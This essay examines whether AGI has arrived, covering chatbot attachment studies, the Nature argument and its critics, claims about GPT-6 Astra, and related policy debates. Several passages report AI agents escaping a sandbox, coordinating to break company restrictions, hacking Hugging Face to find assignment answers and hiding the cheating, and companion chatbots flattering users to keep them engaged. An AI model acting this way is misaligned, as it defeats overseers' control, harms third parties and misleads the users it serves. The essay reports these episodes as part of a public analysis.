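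Manoli and colleagues studied attachment more systematically. They surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, all of whom had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They then interviewed 15 people from each group.

| | Replika users | ChatGPT users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average love for the chatbot, from 0 to 10 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Average trust in how well it performs | 4.5 | 4.5 |
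| Believe that some AI is already sentient | 27% | 9% |
| Believe that AI will never be sentient | 17% | 33% |

The Replika users felt much more love for their chatbot than the ChatGPT users did, but their trust in its performance was no higher. Their affection evidently didn't depend on thinking it was unusually competent. Nor did it generally depend on thinking it was conscious, since nearly three-quarters of them did not believe that any AI was already sentient (able to have good and bad experiences).

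In the interviews, a 52-year-old man described himself as married to his Replika and was expecting a virtual child with it, but he also called their world make-believe and said he wasn't ready to believe that it really had thoughts and feelings. A ChatGPT user who doubted that the chatbot was alive still hesitated to delete the app because that would feel like killing it. Manoli and colleagues call this pattern "bounded personhood", in which people feel deeply attached to a chatbot but don't regard it as a person.

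About half of the interviewed Replika users, however, credited the chatbot with genuine humanlike qualities. The study shows that some people love a chatbot without believing that it has a mind. It can't show how common any of these attitudes are among users in general, because the participants were heavy users, many of them from online communities for fans of the chatbots.

### Why people become attached

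O'Driscoll and Dechant, a clinical psychologist and a computer scientist, describe attachment as a cycle of reward. A lonely or distressed person turns to a chatbot, which replies at once with what sounds like understanding. The person feels better, comes back, reveals more and starts to think the chatbot understands her better than people do. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment, but interviews by Manoli and colleagues contain examples of most of these steps.

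**Social cues.** Companion apps use emotional language, show a face and a name, and bring up things users mentioned before. People respond to such cues partly out of habit. Most of the people Manoli and colleagues interviewed said "please" and "thank you" to their chatbots, even when just getting a task done.

Some users value chatbots for their constant availability. One ChatGPT user said that no human would tolerate someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day. A woman whose disability makes it hard to leave home valued Replika because it probably wouldn't reject her or walk away.

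Telling someone a secret tends to make people feel closer to them, and a secret is easier to tell when the listener won't judge or gossip. One manager asked ChatGPT about things he was too embarrassed to admit not knowing at work. After his son was diagnosed with a chronic illness, another man began to confide in ChatGPT, which he had first used only for medical advice.

**Flattery.** O'Driscoll and Dechant say that developers train companion chatbots to give agreeable replies that keep users engaged. Such replies can harm a user who needs someone to disagree, for example about a delusion or drug use. Lawmakers who have proposed rules for companion chatbots can cite these harms without claiming the chatbots are intelligent.

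**Loneliness.** Many interviewees had turned to a chatbot after a divorce, a move or an illness. In the survey, Replika users reported more depression than ChatGPT users. They also reported more loneliness, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether unhappy people seek out Replika or using it makes them unhappy. O'Driscoll and Dechant cite early research in which AI companions briefly relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did.

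None of these causes of attachment requires general intelligence. A chatbot is always available because its servers are always running. Constantly agreeing with a friend takes less intelligence than knowing when she is making a mistake and how to tell her.

### Attachment, consciousness, social skill and general intelligence

The claims that a chatbot is conscious, that it understands feelings and that it is generally intelligent are separate and need different kinds of evidence. People often treat a strong bond with a chatbot as a sign that all three are true.

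| | What it is | How to find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attachment | A feeling that a user has | Ask the user, or see how she reacts when the service ends |
| Belief that the system is conscious | An opinion that a user holds | Ask the user |
| Skill at reading emotions | An ability of the system | Compare its judgments with what people really felt |
| General intelligence | A broad range of abilities of the system | Test it on many kinds of task, including new ones |

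A user's attachment to an AI system, or belief that it is conscious, is a fact about the user and doesn't directly show what the system can do. Neither do the system's own statements about consciousness. *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?*, in Scientific American, reports that dozens of ChatGPT users contacted its author, a philosopher, early in 2025 because the chatbot had claimed to be "waking up". The article argues that such claims are not evidence for or against consciousness, since chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings and consciousness. It also says that AI may become far more intelligent than people without feeling anything.

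Reading emotions is a real ability, but it can be narrow. A program that detected anger in callers' voices could be better at this than most people and useless for everything else. Some brilliant people are also poor at telling what others feel.

O'Driscoll and Dechant argue that AI can't have true empathy because caring about others depends on being a living thing that can suffer and die. Their argument is about what a machine can feel. Even if they are right, a machine that felt nothing might still recognise sadness accurately and predict what would help.

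Controlled tests of social understanding bear on general intelligence because understanding other people is one part of it. The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues includes social cognition among its ten faculties. A good test needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on whether the user likes the system. Researchers could ask people what they felt when they wrote a message, then have a chatbot and human strangers guess those feelings from the message. They could also ask a companion chatbot and one of its user's close friends to predict the user's answers to 50 new questions.

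User ratings cannot replace such a test. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users rated their chatbot's understanding of other minds more highly than ChatGPT users rated theirs. This might reflect a real difference in ability, but people who love a chatbot may also overestimate its abilities.

Jones and Bergen's experiment provides some indirect evidence about social understanding. To choose a persona that will convince a stranger, a model has to predict what the stranger expects of people and of machines. GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 could play a persona once someone had described it, but apparently couldn't reliably choose a convincing one themselves. The 15-minute study tested GPT-5 only with the persona supplied, so it doesn't show whether newer models can.

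### Bonds that last for months

Attachment could be a better sign of general intelligence than the ELIZA case suggests, because ELIZA's users talked to it briefly, while one of the interviewed Replika users had been in a relationship with his for two years. To sustain a relationship like that, a chatbot has to speak fluently, follow changes of subject and respond to events in the user's life. It may also need to be versatile, since about half of the interviewed Replika users also got practical help from it, such as with writing or learning a language. One woman had a "friend" Replika and a "mentor" Replika, and the mentor gave her advice about her relationship with the friend.

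Keeping up a long relationship through conversation is good evidence of conversational ability, and a Tamagotchi could not do it. It also gives a chatbot many more chances to fail than a five-minute imitation game does.

But an attached user is having what Rapaport calls a friendly conversation. She isn't trying to make the chatbot fail, and she can repair the conversation when it goes wrong. One woman asked her Replika whether unconditional love meant that it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted to take a holiday for a week or two, which she experienced as a break-up. Heartbroken, she begged it to forgive her and deleted the conversation from its memory. An aggressive judge might have treated the strange reply as proof that the chatbot was a machine, but this user already knew that and wanted the relationship to continue.

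Studies of long relationships also leave out most of the people who tried a chatbot, found it dull or confused, and gave up. If a million people try an app and 2% stay for a year, the app has 20,000 devoted users, even though the other 980,000 left. Researchers who interview only the devoted users will hear much more about the app's strengths than its weaknesses.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a companion chatbot with general intelligence has a 95% chance of keeping some users attached for a year, and that a fluent chatbot without it has an 85% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so observing this attachment would raise a 20% probability of general intelligence to only about 22%. The prediction test with 50 new questions would be more informative, especially if the chatbot had to do as well as a friend who had known the user for just as long.

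## The argument that AGI has already arrived

The most developed argument that AGI already exists is based on what language models can do, rather than on layoffs or people's feelings about chatbots. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made it in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before GPT-6 Astra came out. The four authors, who come from philosophy, linguistics, machine learning and cognitive science, argued that leading models already had general intelligence.

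Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already made this claim in 2023, in the Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared that year's models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's computers far exceed its speed, memory and reliability.

The argument in Nature runs roughly like this:

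1. Individual humans have general intelligence.
2. We infer this from their behaviour, without looking inside their heads.
3. We should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Leading language models meet the standard, because they reach the first two of three levels of evidence.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of what they do.
6. Therefore, leading language models have general intelligence.

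Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three levels. The first, named after the Turing test, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues don't require the third level for general intelligence, because very few people reach it.

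They define general intelligence as having enough breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means covering several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means performing strongly in them. They set no exact threshold, but they regard people as clearly having general intelligence and pocket calculators as clearly lacking it. They say a generally intelligent system does not have to be perfect, master every task, think as people do or surpass them.

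### Whether to judge people and machines alike

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, drew many objections from philosophers. Kenny Easwaran questioned the first premise, that people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that people lack it, and they think Turing would have done the same. Easwaran doubts that, because Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer but may never have applied it to intelligence. Rejecting the premise does little to weaken the argument, though. Chen told Johnson that models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do, and someone who thinks neither has it can still ask whether their abilities are comparable.

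The second premise overstates how much we rely on behaviour. Most people would assume that a stranger asleep on a train has general intelligence, because they know she is human and that nearly all adults can talk, plan and learn. In the earlier bar exam example, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1.19. If someone were already 99% sure that a law graduate had general intelligence, a pass would make them about 99.2% sure. The same pass would raise the probability for a machine from 20% to only 23%.

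Chen and colleagues point out that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have provided. This double standard isn't necessarily unfair, because we know so much about people in general that we need less evidence about each new person.

Tim Maudlin makes a related objection to the third premise. He argues that how a system came to produce its answers is part of the evidence. He can usually recognize real fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but he would stop trusting his eyes if he knew that many people had been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a conversation that shows intelligence in a person may be weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine built to produce humanlike conversation. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone never could, because Block's look-up table would produce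 the same output without intelligence.

Maudlin is right that applying different standards can be justified. But his fruit example shows only that the same behaviour can be weaker evidence in a machine, and how much weaker depends on the behaviour. A model trained on a vast number of conversations might imitate a new one fairly well without much understanding. Imitation is less likely to explain Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3's private games, which were new to it. The later results therefore make Maudlin's objection a weaker reason to doubt current models, though they don't affect his claim that intelligence is more than behaviour.

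In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) disputes the fifth premise. He says we have an alternative explanation for language models' intelligent behaviour, that engineers optimised them to predict text, but none for people's. On this view, showing that a system is AGI would require evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for what it does.

But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it manages to solve an unfamiliar problem. Leon Bergen, one of the Nature authors, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci's requirement also has the odd consequence that a machine could meet it only while nobody knew how the machine worked.

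Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, finds it circular to build a system to produce the signs of thought and then treat those signs as evidence that it thinks. This objection is a good reason to discount the first level of evidence, since developers train models to converse well, but it is weaker against the second. Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can write code is hard to distinguish from one that can, because the code either runs or doesn't. The same is true of a difficult proof that a computer can check.

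### Whether high scores show general ability

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject the fourth premise. They argue that benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, so even many high scores are weak evidence of how a model will perform when conditions change. They cite medical studies in which models became unstable after minor changes but stayed accurate without key inputs, which suggests that the models weren't using those inputs. In their view, Chen and colleagues have replaced the original idea of AGI, which stressed flexibility in new situations, with one that current models can satisfy.

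The first ARC-AGI-3 results, in March, supported these critics. The harness probably understated the models' ability, but scores below 1% made it clear that winning olympiad medals did not show a model could learn a simple game as readily as a person.

Astra achieved a near-perfect score with preserved memory in September, so the argument in Nature could have been wrong about the models of February but much closer to the truth about those of the autumn, even with the same premises. But in November, Humanity's First Exam found that the best models still made absurd mistakes on questions most people find easy.

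Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

A more recent study compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two groups' ratings often matched, but they used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment. The models tended to give confident ratings even when the researchers had told them the evidence was uncertain.

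Chen and colleagues can accept that the processes differ, since they don't require machines to think as people do. The difference matters if it makes models fail where people would succeed. The news study found such a failure, but the researchers found it by examining more of the models' behaviour. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that similar behaviour "provides no insight" into whether a system can judge well or generalise. If two systems kept behaving alike across many varied and difficult tests, it would become less likely that only one could generalise.

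Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models hallucinate by saying that people have false memories and biases too, and often state them with confidence. One commenter on the Daily Nous post replied that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge ends, while a model's errors are much harder to predict. The news study supports the commenter if its results are typical, although it covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

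### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Daniel Story argues that Chen and colleagues' comment in Nature is inconsistent. They start from a common definition of a general intelligence as a system that "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". When critics object that some of those tasks involve moving a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric. Story replies that their definition was already anthropocentric. An alien without a body might be intelligent, but it couldn't do everything that people do with their motor systems, so it might not meet the definition.

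Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions. They would do better to drop the first definition and keep only their account of breadth and depth, which doesn't require matching people task by task. But that would weaken the claim. *Turing cycles* (2026), a post on a philosopher's blog, objects to the comment's move from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests something like the robots of science fiction. A system could be broadly intelligent without matching people at nearly everything.

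To counter the claim that general intelligence requires a body, Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner takes the claim to mean that an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings, and he points out that Hawking still had a body and acted on his own goals. Later results support Chen and colleagues better than the Hawking example does. Astra made good use of the constant feedback in ARC-AGI-3's games, though nothing in them resembles the difficulty of moving around a kitchen.

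Conner also finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't start tasks unprompted, but they deny that intelligence requires this. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked. Conner thinks they should have argued for this at greater length. The comparison shows that we can imagine intelligence without initiative, but not that such a system would be *generally* intelligent, because much of what people do well involves deciding what needs doing.

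The evidence on agency has changed since February. One commenter on the post dismissed stories of rebellious chatbots, saying that they only produce text and don't, for example, try to inject code into their servers. In July, as Fried recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped from a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra later worked out the goals of ARC-AGI-3's games without instructions. Both cases suggest that models can find their own steps towards a goal. They don't show that models choose their ultimate goals, so the objection still applies for anyone who thinks general intelligence requires this.

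The last objection concerns sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Children learn a language from far fewer words than a language model needs. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Elisa Freschi thinks this reply overlooks the size of the gap, which suggests to her that babies recognise patterns while models depend on large amounts of data.

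The chess example works only for someone who defines intelligence by what a system can do. Chollet considers the faster learner more intelligent. But on his own test, Astra needed about as few moves as a person to learn a new game, which weakens the objection. A model may therefore learn slowly in training and quickly once in use, much as an adult learns a third language faster than a baby learns a first.

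Lasting memory remains a problem for models that forget everything between sessions. Another commenter, David Duffy, compares these models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely damages memory, and doubts that such deficits show a lack of general intelligence. The comparison is a fair reply to people who treat memory as essential. It is weaker evidence that a model matches a typical adult, which is what "human-level" usually means.

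### What Brockman and Huang said about Astra

Chen and colleagues gave premises that critics could dispute, but the two best-known claims about Astra came with much less support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made one of them at a press briefing for the model's release on 3 September. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman admitted AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He predicted that in a couple of years people would date AGI to about this time, perhaps to this model. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that he left readers to decide for themselves, then added, "I think we're there."

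He was vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that this hadn't happened. He came closest to a criterion when asked about memory. Brockman said the real question is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its internal settings or by writing notes. That is a reasonable thing to look for, but he didn't say how much or how quickly a system would have to learn.

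Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, was blunter, writing "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips that run such models. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he also said Astra had trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. That figure indicates the size of the training run but doesn't measure what the model can do.

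TechSpot (2026) notes that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year and suggests that he was trying to sell chips. His first, in March, did respond to a test, set by the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked him when AI would be able to start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered, "I think it's now," and pointed out that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. Fridman's test is at least clear enough that a system could be shown to fail it. But it requires only the abilities needed to build one successful company, and a company that profited from a short-lived craze could pass.

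Gary Marcus replied that Huang's September post offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of shifting standards. Marcus had helped write *A Definition of AGI*, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage, several of which few people could do. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make up for the lack of evidence in Huang's post.

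Shane Legg, who helped to popularise the term AGI, also thought it was premature to say anyone had achieved it. CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports* says he still gives a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028. Legg works for Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he isn't a disinterested judge either.

OpenAI's own definitions don't establish that Brockman is right. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans "generally smarter than humans" refers to, at which tasks, and with what tools. The Charter's economic definition is somewhat easier to check, and Astra's low score for automating office workflows is evidence against Astra meeting it. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called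 AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

### Setting Astra beside earlier tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published an evaluation of both claims on 10 September. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It also found no generally accepted test, so it compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests, including Turing's game, Nilsson's employment test, ARC-AGI-3 and the Marcus-Brundage tasks.

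The results covered only part of the list. There was strong evidence that Astra could learn unfamiliar games and do mathematics. It did less well on some other hard tests, scoring 57.9% on one that involves working through a computer's command line and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed dimensions. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it.

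The gaps explain why the Society warns against pooling the achievements of different systems, such as the two that worked on the Navier–Stokes proof. Writers can easily do this by accident. If one model converses like a person, a second wins mathematics medals and a third learns new games, it is true that "AI" does all three, but each model might fail at the other two tasks.

The same warning applies to the argument in Nature, which concerns "current LLMs" as a group. To show that any of them had general intelligence, Chen and colleagues would need one model that meets all of the first two levels. Such a model may not be hard to find, since leading models can now do a great many things, but a list of the best results from all of them doesn't prove that one exists.

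The Society's evaluation shows that Brockman and Huang spoke before anyone had collected the evidence that most of these proposals require. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because a system may have an ability that no one has tested, and some of the tests on the list suit robots better than language models.

### Rejecting the question

Some critics think the argument over Astra can't be settled because the question itself is faulty. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a claim that a system is AGI is neither true nor false until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Majumdar measures generality with a weighted average:

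G = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with each task τ drawn from the distribution μ

- A is the AI system, and B is its budget of computing power, memory, time and tools.
- Π is the system's score on a task.
- μ says how likely each task is to come up, and E is the average over tasks drawn in that way.

Suppose a system succeeds at 95% of office tasks and 20% of household tasks. It would score 87.5% on a test with 90% office tasks and 10% household tasks, but 57.5% on a test split evenly between them. The system is the same in both cases, so neither score is its true generality.

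Majumdar also proves that tiny changes to the distribution can make a system stop counting as AGI. In the example, if the pass mark were 87%, moving one percentage point of weight from office tasks to household tasks would lower the score to 86.75%, and the system would fail. This affects only systems near the pass mark, since one that scored 97% on both kinds of task would pass whatever the mixture. Slight changes to the tasks themselves are a bigger problem, because a model that depends on familiar wording might fail every altered version.

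Another proof shows that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. A system therefore can't reliably certify itself. Judges can still test one particular system, because that doesn't require a method that works for all of them. They can draw tasks at random from a stated list and estimate how often the system succeeds, as in the proposed trial of 20 jobs.

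Majumdar is right that claims about AGI should name their tasks, and the same goes for claims that AGI has not arrived. Still, claims that don't name their tasks aren't all meaningless. "Tall" also depends on a comparison group, but most listeners can work out which group the speaker means, and some people are tall by almost any standard.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, propose replacing the term "AGI". They argue that people aren't general at all, because evolution made them good at the tasks that mattered for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory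 and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

One proposed replacement for AGI is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things they can't. Its proponents would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is easier to test than whether it can already do everything.

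Speed of learning is a useful measure, but the new definition keeps much of the old vagueness, because someone still has to decide which tasks are "important", just as someone has to decide which work is economically valuable. It also requires more than human ability, so it can't be used to judge whether a system has reached human level. And the argument against calling people general relies on an unusually strict meaning of the word, since we call a doctor a general practitioner even though she doesn't perform brain surgery.

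Others object that declaring AGI would make no practical difference. *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapon, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded. The essay argues that no particular level of AI ability has such an obvious effect, so people could only identify AGI afterwards, from what it did to the world. Brockman also expects people to settle the question in hindsight, although he thinks he already knows the answer. According to Das in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in February that jagged abilities may make the idea of an "AGI moment" meaningless. Bengio warned that a system could be very weak in some ways and still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

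The policy researcher Helen Toner collects many of the competing definitions of AGI and argues that the term has lost most of its use. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees, replying that a vague destination can still be real and near. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a forum post from January 2025, had made a related argument by comparing AGI to a holiday in New York. People who live far away easily agree to fly there, but they don't start to argue about whether they meant the state or the city, or which Broadway theatre they wanted to visit, until the trip approaches.

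One reader objected that people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, which doesn't mean that it is about to happen. The reader is right that disagreement alone is weak evidence, since people can argue just as much about a place that doesn't exist. But Irving's point still holds. Travellers with a map can tell that a plane over New Jersey is closer to New York than one over Ohio, even if they never agree on where New York begins. For AI, tests have to serve as the map. Tests of learning new tasks, which is Chollet's standard, show that models improved a great deal between March and September 2026.

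## How these signs are used in policy arguments

Governments can't wait for researchers to agree on where AGI begins, because deciding not to regulate AI is also a policy choice. In 2026 lawmakers and their critics cited many of the signs discussed so far, for different purposes. A senator who warns that AI will take people's jobs may only be worried about unemployment, or she may be citing the job losses as proof that machines now match human intelligence, a claim that is much harder to support.

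### Job losses and loneliness in the case for a moratorium

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has raised concerns about job losses and people's reliance on chatbots. On 16 December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building the data centres that run AI. The radio station WCBM quotes him as saying it would "give democracy a chance to catch up". In a CNN interview that month, he cited studies of people who depend on chatbots for emotional support, according to Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as ‘the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity’*. He asked what it would mean for humanity if people got that support from a machine instead of from one another.

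The bill Sanders introduced in March, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), doesn't make the bad argument that a listener could easily draw from these remarks: that AI is replacing workers and winning people's affection, that only a generally intelligent machine could do that, and that governments should therefore stop it. The bill begins with ten items about prominent people in technology and business, most of them warnings or predictions. Six are about jobs, including a prediction by Ford's chief executive that AI will eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade. Another is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". The bill doesn't use the job losses to support Hinton's estimate, and it mentions neither AGI nor emotional reliance on chatbots.

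The moratorium would end once Congress passed laws that require the government to review AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the gains, and prevent new data centres from raising people's electricity bills. None of these conditions requires anyone to decide how intelligent a system is. Sanders seems to be listing separate harms.

His evidence on jobs has a different weakness. It consists of predictions, several of them by people who sell AI, while the job losses that researchers have measured so far are small and concentrated in a few kinds of work. A prediction that AI will replace half of white-collar workers also assumes that AI will be able to do their work, so it can't be independent evidence of that ability.

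We can tell the two kinds of argument apart by asking whether an argument would still support the policy if everyone agreed that no AI system had general intelligence. Sanders's worry about lonely people would, because someone who confides only in a chatbot may be missing something important even if the chatbot is as simple as ELIZA. The case for helping laid-off call-centre workers would too, since they need an income whatever kind of machine replaced them.

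Economic disruption and emotional attachment can justify a policy as harms in themselves, but they add very little support to a policy that assumes general intelligence already exists. For example, governments might be urged to shut down today's models on the grounds that job losses prove the models are AGI. That argument would fail because it assumes that only general intelligence could cause such losses, and automatic telephone exchanges also put people out of work.

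By September 2026 Sanders was proposing a more drastic measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence, and he changed his evidence to match. His office's press release announcing the plan, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention jobs or attachment. Its main example is that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own, sent each other tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find answers for an assignment and tried to hide their cheating.

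This is much better evidence than layoffs would be for Sanders's claim that companies are losing control of their systems. But it doesn't show that the agents could do most of what people can, since a system could be excellent at hacking and poor at many other things.

### Racing and restraining from the same premise

Greg Brockman made his claim about Astra and AGI on the same day that Sanders announced the proposed ban. People who think that AGI or superintelligence is close disagree sharply about what to do. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the US was well ahead of China. Sanders instead wants to ban superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports his worry that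 a system smarter than people could act independently of human control.

Both men assume that superintelligence is near, but their arguments also depend on other assumptions. Trump's argument works only if the country that builds it first can control it and keep its lead. Sanders's works only if the US can enforce a ban and no country outside the ban makes it pointless by continuing development. His bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and he compares the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union.

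Tests of general intelligence can't settle whether to race to build superintelligence or restrain its development. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show whether China would sign a treaty or whether OpenAI could control a more capable model. If two people agree that superintelligence is two years away but want opposite policies, more evidence that it is near won't resolve their disagreement. A supporter of racing should be able to say how much evidence of lost control would change his mind, and a supporter of restraint should be able to say what she would do if China refused to stop.

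Trump also may not have been talking about superintelligence in the usual sense. He has told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, infers that he didn't know the term already had a meaning. If he uses it for all AI, including simple systems such as spam filters, then "whoever wins superintelligence wins" is a claim about the importance of AI in general rather than a forecast.

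In November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", days after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Wang expects AI to vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports his post alongside Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act.

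Even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be evidence only about mathematics, but Wang's forecast covers nearly every field. Hinton's deadline is harder to check. If Congress does nothing and the year passes without a disaster, he could still reasonably say that the chance to prevent one has gone. Both forecasts would be more useful if, like a fair test of AGI, they specified a result that should appear by a certain date.

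### "Decades away"

Some people dismiss the warnings because they think AGI is a long way off. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, calls today's AI "narrow, but powerful tools" and compares it to a huge set of "if-then" rules. It says machines with desires, instincts for self-preservation or humanlike consciousness are decades away, "at least according to researchers".

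The description of current AI is hard to defend. Nobody wrote rules that tell Astra how to play ARC-AGI-3's private games, whereas a programmer did write the rules ELIZA followed. "Narrow" is also an odd word for a model that handles both tax returns and number theory. Researchers disagree about whether AGI is decades away. Shane Legg gives even odds of "minimal" AGI by 2028, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts superintelligence 1 to 10 years away, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

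Even if Townhall were right about the timing, its conclusion would still need the premise that only a machine with humanlike desires or consciousness can do serious harm. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which did damage whether or not the agents wanted anything. When someone dismisses a worry because AGI is far off, it helps to name the specific harm and ask whether it requires AGI. A wave of cyberattacks would not, though permanently losing control of the world to machines might.

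The same goes for jobs. Telling workers not to worry because AGI is decades away assumes that only AGI could replace them, which is the reverse of the mistake in the crude argument for a moratorium. A better reason for calm is that US unemployment is still about 4% and most employers who use AI haven't cut staff, though that could change next year whether or not AGI arrives.

### Whose interests AGI talk serves

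Townhall also argues that warnings of catastrophe are partly a sales pitch. Customers who believe a product could end civilisation may conclude that it is powerful enough to improve their business, and the warnings may attract investors and talented staff. On this view, Sanders is basing his policy on claims made by executives he distrusts.

Companies do have an incentive to announce that superintelligence is near, and they might do so whether or not it is. Their announcements are therefore weak evidence, as are the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. But the announcements aren't evidence against the claim, because a self-interested claim can be true. People who dismiss it only because of who made it are ignoring whatever other evidence there is.

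Some statements are also against the speaker's interests. Few companies would want to publicly admit that their agents had hacked another firm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would make such an admission 60% of the time if its systems were hard to control and 5% of the time if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 12, and the admission raises a 20% probability that the systems are hard to control to 75%. A few current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, have endorsed Sanders's bill, although it would ban something their employers may be trying to build. Their support is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, because these companies employ thousands of people and a few could be found to support almost anything.

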